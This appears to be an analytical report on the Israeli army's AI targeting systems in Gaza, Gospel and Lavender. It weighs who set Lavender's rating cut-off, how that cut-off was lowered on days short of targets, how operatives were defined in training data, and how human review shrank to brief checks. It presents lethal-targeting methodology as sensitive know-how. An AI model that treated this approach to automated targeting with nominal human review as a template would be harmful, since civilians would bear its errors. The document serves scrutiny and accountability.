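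Meanwhile, the unit was losing the people best placed to notice such mistakes. Three of the *Post*'s sources said it had cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it regarded as resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, one source said, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Former commanders of the unit met to share worries about a "religious attitude toward AI".

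An analyst could open the information behind a prediction, but the reports that went to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. A general who wanted to treat the software's findings with extra caution could not have told which ones they were. "Everything was treated as the same," said a former senior official, who doubted that even the person writing the report always knew the difference.

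The NZ Herald text also includes the army's defence that its targeting became more accurate as it got better at compiling information, and that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians. But Tal Mimran, the former legal adviser who defends the army's review process, said that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but not, in his view, its quality.

The critics in this dispute are mostly anonymous former officers, and at least some of them had lost an argument about how to run the unit. Two former senior commanders also blame the emphasis on AI for the failure to foresee the Hamas attack, a theory that suits people who had opposed that emphasis. The *Post* describes an analyst who had obtained Hamas's plans but couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time, which is a failure of management more than of software. The complaint about unlabelled intelligence, however,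 describes a specific gap in the reports, and the army could easily disprove it by publishing a report. Sariel said in September 2024 that he would step down, while facing questions about the October attack, not about the targeting in Gaza.

### "Why not 5,000?"

When the war began, the demand for targets came from the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Kingsley, Bergman and Odenheimer spoke to more than 110 officials, both supporters and critics of Netanyahu, for *How Netanyahu Prolonged the War in Gaza to Stay in Power*, published in the *New York Times* in July 2025. They report that he briefly visited the army's underground command centre in Tel Aviv at about ten in the morning on 7 October, and that his first real decision of the war was to have the generals bomb Gaza much harder than in earlier campaigns.

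Shortly afterwards the generals loosened the rules, expanding the set of military targets that their subordinates could strike pre-emptively and raising the number of civilians an officer could endanger. The first change added targets without any help from software, because officers could now bomb buildings that had been off limits the day before.

Nahum Barnea, a columnist at the Israeli daily Yedioth Ahronoth, told the best-known story about Netanyahu and the number of targets in a profile of Herzi Halevi, Kochavi's successor as chief of staff. *Bomb with everything you have* (Prashad, 2025) gives the longer English version. Halevi told a cabinet meeting on 9 October that the air force had attacked 1,500 targets in the 48 hours since the Hamas attack. Netanyahu banged on the table and asked, "Why not 5,000?" Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. "I'm not interested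 in targets," Netanyahu said. "Take down houses. Bomb with everything you have."

*Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (Anzalone, 2025), a second English account, reports the same exchange but gives the figure as 1,500 targets *a day*. That is almost certainly a mistake, because it would make 3,000 targets by 9 October, and the army's own count on 11 October was only 2,687. Anzalone's claim that Netanyahu wanted 5,000 a day is wrong for the same reason. Prashad's version fits the army's count.

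Kingsley and colleagues report a similar conversation with different numbers. In their version, Halevi says the air force has hit a thousand targets, and Netanyahu replies dismissively, "One thousand? I want 5,000." They do not include Halevi's reply or the remark about houses. Ynet's *How ceasefire talks and coalition politics shaped Israel’s war strategy* repeats the line but adds no support, because it only summarizes their article. Netanyahu did not respond to the detailed list of findings they sent him. He called the report defamatory after publication, according to The Media Line's *NYT*, but he was responding to the investigation as a whole, not to this exchange in particular.

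Netanyahu therefore probably demanded 5,000 targets, but it is much less certain that he used the words about houses. Two newspapers reported the number, though the same person may have told both. Only Barnea reported the harsher remark, in a profile published as Halevi left office. The profile shows Halevi insisting on approved targets while the prime minister shouts, and Halevi's friends would have had good reason to remember it that way.

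If the exchange took place roughly as Barnea reported it, Netanyahu was asking for destruction on a certain scale, and the need for approved targets stood in the way. The prime minister has no role in the army's procedure for approving a target, but he had ultimate authority over strategy and could tell the chief of staff that the bombing was too slow. Halevi's answer also shows that the approval process still limited the air force on the third day of the war. The army did not reach 5,000 that week. At the average rate of the first 35 days, it would have passed that number on about the twelfth day.

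### Fifteen thousand targets in 35 days

The army announced that it had attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza by 10 November 2023. +972 Magazine compares this figure with those for the four previous large operations, and dividing each total by the operation's length gives the daily rates.

| Operation | Days | Targets attacked | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
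| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The totals are rough. The air force's figure of 3,600 for the first hundred hours is hard to reconcile with the 2,687 that the army's spokesman gave on the fifth day. The air force and the spokesman may have counted different things, since one building can contain several targets and aircraft can hit one target several times. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian who interviewed soldiers about the systems, calculated that the army was hitting about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. That rate can only describe short bursts, since it would amount to 2,880 targets in a full day.

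None of these figures shows how many targets came from the Gospel. The *Post* reports that the army's press release of 2 November, the closest thing to an official number, said the system had helped to bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza. But at 429 targets a day, the whole campaign would have reached about 11,600 by then. Either the Gospel had a part in nearly every strike, or the army was crediting it with the whole target operation's work. The second seems more likely, because the release came with dramatic music and a video of exploding buildings, which suggests it was meant as publicity.

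Much of the increase came from targets that took little work to detect. Of the 2,687 targets in the first five days, the army classed 1,329 as power targets, the large civilian structures mentioned earlier. It had struck nine power targets in the whole of the 2021 war. An officer who took part in earlier offensives said he and his colleagues had orders to look for high-rises in which they could attribute "half a floor" to Hamas. A former intelligence official said Hamas was everywhere in Gaza, and anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target would find a way. The army maintains that these buildings contained headquarters and other military assets. Even if each of them did, the rise from nine to 1,329 mostly reflects a decision about what was worth bombing.

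Daniel Hagari, the army's chief spokesman, announced on 9 October that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, told military reporters that every attack had a legitimate military target, but that the air force was striking whole neighbourhoods on a large scale rather than surgically.

### Orders from above and initiative from below

Officers who spoke to the *Guardian* in 2024 described constant pressure for more targets. One source told +972 Magazine that a senior intelligence officer had instructed subordinates after 7 October to "kill as many Hamas operatives as possible". The *Post* reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target factory and used the Gospel to add hundreds of targets quickly when the target bank ran low.

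No order setting a daily number of targets has become public. The accounts describe a general demand for more targets, which each level passed to the one below. Some people met it by lowering the rating cut-off and others by checking less.

One officer told +972 Magazine that he had once added about 1,200 new targets to the tracking system, "totally of my own accord", because the army was carrying out fewer attacks. Anzalone quotes this as an example of soldiers changing Lavender's inputs so that it would mark more people, but the officer described adding people to the system that followed marked men, and did not say that he had altered anyone's rating. He also said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that "such decisions were not made at high levels".

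This is a single anonymous recollection, but it is unusually useful because the officer is blaming himself. It suggests that by then he saw a lull in the bombing as a problem for him to solve. No general needed to set the number for that week, because the generals had already created the expectation and he had access to the system and acted on it.

### Did the pace create the targets, or the targets the pace?

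Two explanations fit most of these facts. One is that political and military leaders wanted bombing on a new scale and used the systems to carry it out. The other is that the campaign could reach that scale only because the army had learned to produce targets quickly. In that case, the people who produced the targets would have gained *effective authority*, the power to determine what the army strikes, whoever signs the order.

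The order of events favours the first explanation, because no surge in machine output preceded the decision to bomb harder. Netanyahu gave his instruction on the first morning. The air force then attacked about 540 targets a day for five days, using a bank that analysts had spent years compiling, and an average of about 410 a day over the next thirty days. The *Post*'s sources say that the army turned to the Gospel to refill the bank only after it ran low. Some of the older entries presumably came from the Gospel too, because the army had been using it since 2021.

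The leaders' wishes do not explain why the pace held, because air force commanders in 2014 and 2021 would also have liked more targets and still ran out. In 2023 the air force struck at about three times the earlier rate and still had targets after five weeks. Two people familiar with the operation told the *Post* that AI had let the campaign continue without interruption. Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that this acceleration, together with looser limits on civilian deaths, produced a higher death toll than people had previously imagined.

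But the army also had the Gospel in 2021 and ran short of targets after ten days, so something else must have changed by 2023. The system may have improved in those two years, and ground troops were also finding targets from late October. The wider rules set on the first day probably mattered at least as much, because they let analysts keep suggestions they would once have had to discard. A list of low-ranking Hamas members' homes adds very few targets if the army does not bomb such homes.

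The claim about the intelligence branch's influence is harder to assess. A long list of targets does not oblige commanders to strike any of them, but they can choose only from the targets they are given, and these commanders did not know which ones an algorithm had suggested. That gave Unit 8200 and the targeting division considerable influence over which buildings and people the army attacked. There is much less evidence that they influenced how many, since the demand for numbers came from above them.

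On the present evidence, leaders set the pace of strikes at the beginning, and the capacity to produce targets, including the wider rules, determined how long the air force could sustain it. The army could test this with its target bank, using the date each target was approved, where the suggestion came from and the date of any strike. If the bank was nearly empty for most of October and November, and strikes rose and fell with each day's new entries, production was setting the pace. Commanders were setting it if thousands of approved targets lay unused while they chose among them.

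The share of proposed targets that commanders rejected would also help, as would any written order giving a daily number, especially if its date showed whether it came before or after the intelligence branch reported what it could supply. Records from a day when the Gospel was out of service would be even more useful. If the bombing continued at the same rate, the army needed the system less than it implied in its press release.

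## Who decided what rating made a person a target?

The wider rules of October 2023 let the army attack low-ranking members of Hamas, but it didn't know who many of them were. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. In earlier wars analysts had built a case against each of a few dozen senior men, but they could not do the same for tens of thousands of junior ones. The insiders say the army turned to Lavender, which gives almost every resident of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. Someone then had to choose the rating above which the army would treat a man as a militant.

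### From known militants to a rating

The process starts with surveillance data. In the interview *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (2026), Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rehak, a computer scientist, say Israel's data on people in Gaza includes phone locations, messages, video footage, payments and family ties. They published a legal study of Lavender in June 2026. They drew their list from journalists' reports, so it does not independently confirm those reports.

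The software scores everyone by the characteristics, called features, that they share with a set of people the army already believes to be militants. Three people familiar with the systems told the *Washington Post*, in an article the NZ Herald reprinted, that the signs Yossi Sariel mentions in his book (a shared chat group or frequent changes of phone and address) could raise a person's score, as could being named in Hamas files.

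The same three people said that Unit 8200 developed Lavender in 2020 and that the score estimates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. The officers who spoke to Abraham are therefore no longer the only sources for the claim that Lavender rates people, although an anonymous source may have talked to both publications.

These features vary widely in quality. A Hamas file that lists a man as a fighter is direct evidence about him, whereas changing phones is only something that militants may do more often than other people. The rating combines both kinds of evidence in one number, so an officer who sees only the number cannot tell whether it comes from a captured membership list or from many weak signs.

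Rehak describes the rating as a statistical likeness converted to a scale of 1 to 100, so a rating of 80 does not mean an 80% chance that the man is a militant. This is because the method, positive-unlabeled learning, has no list of confirmed civilians to learn from. The people who are not on the army's list of known militants include militants whom the army has missed.

Under two conditions, simple arithmetic connects likeness to probability. Everyone on the list must really be a militant, and the list must be a fair sample of all militants. Then

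P(on the list, given the features) = *c* × P(militant, given the features)

where *c* is the share of all militants whom the army has already listed. Suppose that the army has listed one militant in five, so that *c* is 0.2, and that one in ten of the people with a certain combination of features is on the list. Dividing 0.1 by 0.2 gives 0.5, so half of the people with those features are militants. To turn ratings into probabilities, an engineer therefore has to estimate *c*, which means guessing how many militants the army does not know about. The software can put people in order without that guess, but somebody must check a sample by hand to find out what a rating of 80 is worth.

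Both conditions look doubtful in Gaza. If Israel had not tracked junior operatives, its list had too few of the people it wanted to find, and the software would have learned mostly the traits of better-known militants. There is also testimony that some people on the list were not militants.

### Who counted as a Hamas operative

A source who worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers, who fight fires and dig people out of bombed buildings, in its training examples. He said the team also used data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. People in either job may also belong to Hamas's armed wing, but the job alone doesn't establish that they do.

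A wrong training example does more damage than a wrong entry on an ordinary list because it also affects how the software rates other people. A rescue worker's phone might show messages to the rest of a crew, calls at all hours and trips to recently bombed sites. Software that has learned to associate this pattern with militants will give higher ratings to others who show it, including some who have never worked for Hamas in any capacity. The source also concluded that Lavender became more likely to pick out civilians when the army applied it to the whole population.

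He did not say how many such people the team had included. The effect would be small if twenty of ten thousand examples were rescue workers, but large if two thousand were. His is the only account of the training data from somebody close to the work. The army could easily check it, since the list of examples must exist, or have existed, as a file.

On this evidence, the data scientists chose the examples. The source does not name them or say whether a lawyer or a senior intelligence officer approved the list. *From Traffic Analysis to Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on the army's website, gives some idea of how Unit 8200 organizes such work. In it, three officers, G., G. and L., describe changes at the unit's Data Analytics Center. They explain that a user can enter known members of terrorist cells and get recommendations of others who have behaved similarly. The user then tells the machine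 which recommendations were good, and it improves.

The center also created the job of "data science domain expert" for people from ordinary intelligence work, who take a course in machine learning and join a team of developers. The expert turns an intelligence problem into one that software can solve, decides how to measure success, directs the collection of labeled examples and analyzes the errors. According to G. and colleagues, only a few people build the tools, while the rest learn to use them.

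The paper is undated and never mentions Lavender, and the Data Analytics Center is not the Data Science and AI Center. But if the unit divided the work on Lavender in a similar way, a handful of specialists decided whether a rescue worker counted as an operative, and most officers who later used the ratings had no part in that decision. The tool also depends on how its builders measure success. A team that mainly wants to avoid missing militants will build a different tool from one that mainly wants to avoid marking civilians.

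It is harder to say who chose the features. Sariel wrote that people select the first ones and the machine later finds more on its own. If Lavender worked like this, Unit 8200 chose the first features, but perhaps no one decided that some of the later ones should count against a man.

What a feature indicates can also change. Frequent moves may have been a useful sign in peacetime, but Human Rights Watch reports that on 13 October 2023 the army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to go south within 24 hours. If Lavender still counted changes of address in the same way, obeying the order could have raised people's ratings and put some of them past the cut-off without anyone lowering it. None of the insiders says whether the engineers corrected for this.

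### The colonel's lecture

The best evidence about who set the cut-off is the February 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University's AI Week. The speaker, the head of Unit 8200's Data Science and AI Center, is known publicly only as Col. Yoav. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said the unit takes an original group, works out its members' close personal connections, calculates the relevant features and ranks the people it finds.

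+972 Magazine later obtained footage of the lecture, in which Yoav says, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." This is the clearest statement by any Israeli officer that people chose a cut-off. But in the magazine's article, Abraham added in square brackets that this was the threshold "at which to attack a target". Yoav may instead have meant the rating at which a name went to an analyst for further work, since he also said that "people of flesh and blood" eventually take the decisions.

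"We" is ambiguous too. It could mean his own center, Unit 8200 or the army as a whole. It most naturally means the center, since he was explaining its work to an audience interested in AI. If so, the data scientists set the cut-off, at least technically, in 2021, when the army first used the tool. The lecture cannot show who set it after 7 October 2023.

Yoav's description also helps explain some of the errors that insiders later reported. A search that begins with a militant's personal connections puts his family under close scrutiny. Officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender sometimes mistakenly marked militants' relatives, police officers, civil defense workers, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. Several of these mistakes come from confusing closeness to a militant with membership in his organization. Woodcock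 describes the rating as a measure of "membership in or closeness to" an armed group, which has the same ambiguity.

Yoav said these methods had helped the army produce 200 new targets during the 2021 operation, according to The Jerusalem Post. That is 20 a day over about ten days, few enough for a team of analysts to study each one. In the later war, the insiders say, Lavender marked 37,000 people. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the 200 may include buildings, but the army was clearly using its software on a far larger scale.

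### A lower cut-off on days without targets

B. gave +972 Magazine the only detailed account of changes to the cut-off during the war. On a day without enough targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." He linked this to constant pressure on his team to supply more targets, and said they had got through their existing targets very quickly.

An invented example shows why the change matters. A territory has 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are militants. At a high cut-off, a rating system finds 60% of the militants and wrongly marks 0.2% of everyone else. Lowering the cut-off raises those figures to 80% and 0.8%.

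| | High cut-off | Lower cut-off | People added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militants marked | 18,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| Others marked | 1,940 | 7,760 | 5,820 |
| Total marked | 19,940 | 31,760 | 11,820 |
| Share of those marked who are militants | 90% | 76% | 51% |

If an army tested this system at the high cut-off, it would find that nine in ten of the people it marked were militants. If it then lowered the cut-off, that share would fall to about three in four, and the earlier test result would no longer apply to the list. As the last column shows, only about half of the people it added would be militants.

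The last column also comes closest to what B. describes. His team lowered the threshold when it had run out of people above the old one. If the army in the example had already attacked everyone above the high cut-off, all its new targets would come from the added group.

In the example, the system classifies 98.6% of the population correctly at either cut-off, because almost everyone is a civilian with a low rating. An officer could therefore truthfully say that lowering the cut-off had not made the system less accurate, even though it had quadrupled the number of civilians marked.

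The size of the drop depends on the invented percentages, and nobody outside the army knows the real ones. But there would be some drop whatever the real percentages are, unless the rating is worthless. A rating is only useful if people with higher ratings are more likely to be militants, which means the people just below any cut-off are less likely to be militants than those above it.

The insiders' best-known statistic for Lavender's reliability is that 90% of a sample of marked people proved to have links to Hamas. None of the accounts gives the cut-off the army used for that check or on any other date, so the figure may not hold for people marked on days when the army had lowered the cut-off.

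### Thirty-seven thousand people

The same problem affects the figure of 37,000, the most widely quoted number about Lavender. The figure is consistent with another remark in the April 2024 article, in which an officer called C. told +972 Magazine that if one attack did not go ahead, there were "another 36,000 waiting".

The 37,000 people marked were about one in 62 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Nearly all of them were men or boys, so they made up about one in 31 of Gaza's males, including infants. One source said Lavender had marked some minors, because being over 17 was usual for an operative but "not a condition".

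B. said that 37,000 was the number at its peak, and that it changed all the time because it depended "on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". The figure therefore counts the people above one particular cut-off at one unspecified time, not the people the army attacked or killed. The IDF says that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, but a list of about that length doesn't show that the right people are on it, because anyone who can move the cut-off can produce one.

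The common estimate that the army wrongly marked 3,700 people is probably too low. It applies the 10% error rate from a sample check to the list at its longest, 37,000 people. The cut-off was probably lower then than at the time of the check, though this is unproven, and a lower cut-off would have raised the error rate.

B.'s phrase about setting the bar may refer to lowering the rating that makes a person a target, or to redefining a Hamas operative, which changes the examples that the software learns from and so the ratings themselves. He seems to have had both in mind, because he said that at times the army defined an operative "more broadly" and the machine began to flag police officers and civil defense personnel. He thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them, since they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

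Broadening the definition of an operative is more serious than lowering the cut-off, which admits weaker evidence that a man belongs to the armed wing. The broader definition changes what the evidence must show, so a man may get a high rating because the software has correctly identified him as a policeman. Under Israel's own reading of the law, a policeman is a lawful target only if he also belongs to the armed wing or takes a direct part in the fighting.

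Another of the article's sources, who criticized Lavender's inaccuracy, doubted that anyone had clearly defined a Hamas operative. He asked whether the term covered someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or someone who had left it. Lawyers and intelligence officers should answer these questions. If they don't, whoever compiles the training examples has to answer them by choosing which names to include.

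### Who ordered the changes

No public source names anyone who ordered a change to the threshold. B. says "we" when he describes attacking at a lower threshold and "they" when he describes the people shouting for more targets. He does not say whether "they" chose the lower threshold or only demanded more targets and left his team to work out how to produce them. The article also doesn't identify who broadened the definition of an operative.

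B. was a senior officer who used the system, so he probably knew where his instructions came from. Abraham may not have asked him, or may have left out the answer to avoid exposing him. B.'s testimony establishes, as far as one witness's can, that the cut-off moved, but not who moved it.

There are three main possibilities. Officers in the target room may have been able to change the setting themselves. They may have asked the data scientists for a longer list, which would fit Yoav's remark that "we" determine the threshold. Or a superior in the intelligence branch may have ordered a lower number, for that day or in general. The changes B. describes followed the daily supply of targets, which fits a decision made close to the target room better than a formal order from the general staff, though a superior could have ordered a change every morning. Broadening the definition, however, would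 normally require somebody to alter the training examples, so that points towards the data scientists or an instruction to them.

Nothing in these accounts shows that Sariel, Yoav, a commander in Southern Command or a politician chose a rating. Sariel commanded the unit that built the tool, so he bears responsibility for what it developed, but this does not show that he lowered the cut-off on a particular day. Woodcock and Rehak say only that somebody "can" set a threshold in the system, without saying who.

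The Intelligence Directorate formally decides what makes a person a target, but the army's public description of its procedure mentions no office with the power to set a qualifying rating. An unpublished order may assign that power.

The importance of who set the cut-off depends on how it was used. The army's description of its procedure implies that the cut-off only determined which names analysts would investigate next. In that case, a fairly junior officer could lower it without much danger, because a proper investigation would clear people who had been wrongly flagged. Insiders say officers treated anyone above the cut-off as a militant unless something was obviously wrong. If so, whoever changed the setting was in effect deciding who could be killed in thousands of cases at once, whatever their rank.

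Lavender produced the ratings, but Yoav's and B.'s insider accounts both describe people choosing the cut-off that made someone a target. B. says they lowered it because they wanted more targets.

### A database or a rating system?

The IDF disputes the premise of this account. In April 2024 it replied that Lavender is "simply a database" and that the army has no AI that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict" who is one. The first claim is easier to accept than the second.

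A database can also be a rating system. It stores a record for each person, with fields such as name, address, phone numbers and known contacts. A program can calculate a rating from those fields and add it to the record. Setting a cut-off is then an ordinary search, such as for every record rated above 85. An officer who received only the search results might call this system a target machine, while an engineer might call it a database because it is mostly stored records.

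The *Post* uses both descriptions. The text in the NZ Herald calls Lavender an algorithmic program that scores people, and also reports that soldiers compared photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members "in the Lavender database". None of the *Post*'s sources seems to have thought the descriptions conflicted.

The army's own account of the database also suggests that Lavender does more than store information. The IDF warns that inclusion alone cannot make a person a target, which makes sense only if inclusion counts toward that decision. So people or software must select the entries, or mark some of them, by a standard connected with membership of an armed group. An analyst could do that by hand, which would make Lavender a list of suspects with no prediction involved, but the army has never explained how a person is added.

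The second claim conflicts with Yoav's lecture. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports him saying that the army used its AI system in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile units and other terrorists in Gaza. The army's denial covers any AI system, so the two conflict even if Yoav wasn't talking about Lavender. G. and colleagues also write on the army's website about improving "existing ML [machine learning] engines for target identification".

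One defense of the denial is that it is in the present tense, and the army might have stopped using the 2021 tool before April 2024. Nobody has said so, however, and the insiders describe using a very similar tool in the autumn of 2023. Another defense is that "identify" has a technical meaning in the army's procedure, where only an authorized person can identify a target, so software never identifies anyone, however many names it produces. But that definition doesn't cover "tries to predict", which fits the ranking that Yoav described.

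Woodcock makes the opposite mistake by saying that the Israeli military describes Lavender as an advanced system for tracking down and targeting militants. The army has not described Lavender that way in its published statements, and has consistently called it a database. The evidence against the army's denial comes from Yoav's description of his unit's methods and from the insiders, not from an admission by the army.

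Lavender is probably a database that includes ratings or draws on them. Two sets of anonymous sources describe the ratings, and Yoav's lecture shows that Unit 8200 had the method before the war, although he did not name the tool.

The army's later statements are narrower. In its reply to *NAZA* of 1 October 2026, which Ben Kimon reproduces, it calls Lavender "a database that assists intelligence analysts" and says that AI has never "independently" selected targets. Both statements would be true even if software rated every person in Gaza, as long as a human made the selection. Neither that reply nor the June 2024 page repeats the claim that the army has no AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

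## Who decided how much human checking was enough?

A low cut-off does little damage if analysts properly investigate everyone above it. In earlier wars, before the army could kill a man in his home, an officer had to "incriminate" him, which meant the slow work of building an individual case. According to +972 Magazine, the officer cross-checked the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's armed wing, found his address and contact details, and then established when he was at home.

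Once the army went after the whole armed wing, it had to accept fewer targets, a slower campaign or less human checking, and the insiders say it chose less checking.

### Several hundred names, 90% correct

According to the insiders, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool for roughly the first two weeks. Intelligence staff then checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. They concluded that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, so the army let officers adopt its lists wholesale. If Lavender marked a man as a militant, officers were to treat that more or less as an order. They no longer had to find out why the software had marked him or look at the intelligence behind the rating.

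The article's account of the programs that tracked men to their homes also fits this timing. They held only several thousand names at first. One source said that when the army's brigades entered Gaza a few weeks later, the army added everyone Lavender had marked.

Testing a random sample by hand was a sensible thing to do, and several hundred names are enough for a fair estimate. If a share *p* of a sample of *n* people proves correct, the usual 95% margin of error is

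1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a sample of 300 and a result of 90%, the margin of error is about three and a half percentage points, so the true figure for the list they tested was probably between 87% and 93%. Doubling the sample would have cut the margin only to about two and a half points. On a list of 37,000 people marked at the same cut-off, a 10% error rate means 3,700 wrongly marked, or between about 2,400 and 5,000 once the margin is included.

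Much more depends on what the checkers counted as correct. The article describes the test as one of "affiliation with Hamas", but says elsewhere that the remaining 10% were not members of the armed wing. These standards differ because Hamas had governed Gaza for sixteen years and employed police officers and clerks, who might pass a test of affiliation without ever having been fighters. Suppose that 270 of 300 people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, but that 45 of them (an invented figure) worked only for its civil government. The share who belonged to the armed wing would then be 75%, and the expected number of mistakes in a list of 37,000 would rise from 3,700 to 9,250. A larger sample would not have exposed this problem, because every extra case would have been judged by the same definition.

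The value of the check also depended on what evidence the checkers used. Finding a man's name in a captured membership file would give them good grounds for saying that Lavender was right, but if they only reread the phone contacts that had produced his rating, they would tend to agree with the software because they were relying on the same data. The insiders describe the check as manual but don't say what evidence it used.

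A test of affiliation also did not cover the mistake that one of the sources, the senior officer B., considered the most common. He said that a target would often give his phone to his son, an older brother or "just a random man", and the army would bomb that person at home with his family. Lavender could be right about the phone's original owner while the army killed somebody else. B. gave no rate for such errors, but if Lavender was right about 90% of owners and, hypothetically, nine in ten of those still had their phones, only 81% of strikes would be aimed at the right man.

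According to Tahir (2026), in *Inside the killing machine*, the film *NAZA* includes the claim that Lavender earmarked up to 70,000 phone numbers as potential targets, with an accepted error rate. This may be the same list as the 37,000 people, counted in phones. The accuracy of a list of phones depends on how well the army knew who was carrying them.

### Who gave the approval?

The published account does not say who decided. It says that "the army authorized the sweeping use of the system", and "the army" could mean anyone from the head of a target room to the chief of staff.

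The written procedure suggests that the Intelligence Directorate made the decision. The directorate wrote the rules on identifying targets, so a proper waiver should have come from its head or someone with delegated authority. Intelligence staff also carried out the test. But the formal procedure may not show who actually decided. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by the analyst Noah Sylvia, notes that targeting procedures are believed to have differed between sectors and commanders. A regional commander may have read the result and told his own target rooms to rely on the lists.

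Abraham attributes the "sweeping approval" to adopt Lavender's lists only to the army. None of his sources says that a lawyer agreed to let officers skip the underlying intelligence, and none mentions a politician. Another officer, A., told +972 Magazine that the army's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval", but he was talking about the number of civilians a strike could kill.

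The decision was probably deliberate. Officers would not pull several hundred files in the second week of a war without a purpose, and the insiders say the approval followed from the result. Someone must have ordered the test, and that person or another must have judged that 90% was good enough.

### Twenty seconds to recognize a man's voice

"At first, we did checks to ensure that the machine didn't get confused," B. said, but later "we only checked that [the target] was a man". The army assumed that the armed wings had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. Telling a male voice from a female one was quick, and B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

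The figure of 20 seconds comes from B. alone, though it has appeared in so many places that it can look like a general finding. UPI (2024), for example, quoted it from the *Guardian* and wrote that the newspaper had confirmed +972 Magazine's report. But the newspaper and the magazine had the same six witnesses, so both were quoting one officer's estimate of his own work, and other people may have taken longer.

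The content of the check is better established. Abraham attributes the rule about men to "sources" in the plural, and a person familiar with the systems separately told the *Washington Post* that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

This review is an early stage of targeting, so the army's usual objection to its insiders, that they saw only the early stages, has little force here. A military official told i24NEWS that a separate officer verifies the analysts' work, and B., a senior officer who said he gave approval, may have been that officer. He also acknowledged that a later examination of civilian harm could still stop the strike.

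Listening for a man's voice would catch very few of the errors that the insiders reported. It could reveal that a target had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother. A policeman, a rescue worker or a man with the same name as a militant would pass the check. The sources said there was no mechanism for detecting when Lavender had marked a civilian man by mistake.

Even this check seems to have failed at least once. According to Tahir, an officer in *NAZA* says Lavender flagged an 80-year-old woman and the army bombed her house with her family inside. The officer says the mistake troubled the intelligence community "on a professional level". Perhaps nobody listened to the phone, or a male relative was using it, or the check was not in force at the time. Tahir gives no date or place, and one case cannot show how often this happened.

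### From two pieces of intelligence to one, and sometimes none

The *Post*'s December 2024 investigation describes the same loosening as a cut in the number of sources required. Two people familiar with the work said that a rule had required two pieces of "human-derived intelligence" to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. The text in the NZ Herald does not define the phrase, which could mean reports from informants or any material that a person, rather than software, had assessed.

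An intelligence officer told the newspaper that in some cases soldiers in "the Gaza division" who were poorly trained in using the technology attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction at all. Another person said, "You start with Lavender, and then you do the intelligence work." This person considered it acceptable to cut that work in half in wartime, but said that "then they sometimes cut all the work".

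This fits +972 Magazine's account reasonably well. The requirement would have fallen from two pieces of intelligence to one when the war began, and to none after the test about two weeks later. That would also explain why B. remembered doing real checks at first. Abraham's sources describe the last step as a rule for all of Lavender's junior targets, whereas the *Post*'s say it happened "sometimes" and "in some cases". The *Post* also reports that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week, with B.'s 20 seconds near the bottom of the range.

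Soldiers in some units also obtained photographs of people inside their homes and used facial recognition to match them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The officer thought the matches were accurate, but some of his colleagues worried that nobody was confirming that the men were still active in the organization. A match could show that the man in the house was the man in the database, but not whether he belonged in the database. The old second source had helped to establish that.

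A second source can reduce errors even if analysts are no better than the software. If 3,700 of 37,000 people were marked by mistake, and analysts using fresh evidence caught four out of five of those mistakes but wrongly cleared one real militant in twenty, the list would shrink to about 32,400 people, including 740 marked by mistake. The error rate would fall from 10% to 2.3%, and the army would lose 1,665 genuine targets. This only works if the analysts use evidence that did not already go into the rating, which is presumably why the older rules called for independent sources.

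### The case for checking lightly

Two of the officers who told +972 Magazine that targets were checked only lightly also defended the practice. "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target," one said, and for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". He thought only senior commanders justified an officer's effort. For the rest, he was willing to accept the software's margin of error and the risk of attacking by mistake.

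In *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, an opinion article for Israel National News, Neustein (2026) argues that time pressure made Lavender necessary. Israel was fighting on several fronts with an army of reservists, Neustein writes, while Hamas held more than 240 hostages and foreign governments pressed for a quick end to the war. People could not cross-reference phone records, surveillance footage and faces fast enough to produce tens of thousands of targets in weeks. Neustein argues that without Lavender, the army would have given up on individual targets and flattened whole areas instead.

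The real shortage of time doesn't explain why the review had to be so short. The *Post* reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the target factory. The table shows how long they would have needed to review all 37,000 people if they had split the work equally.

| Time per person | Total | Per soldier, among 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 6 hours |
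| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 62 hours |
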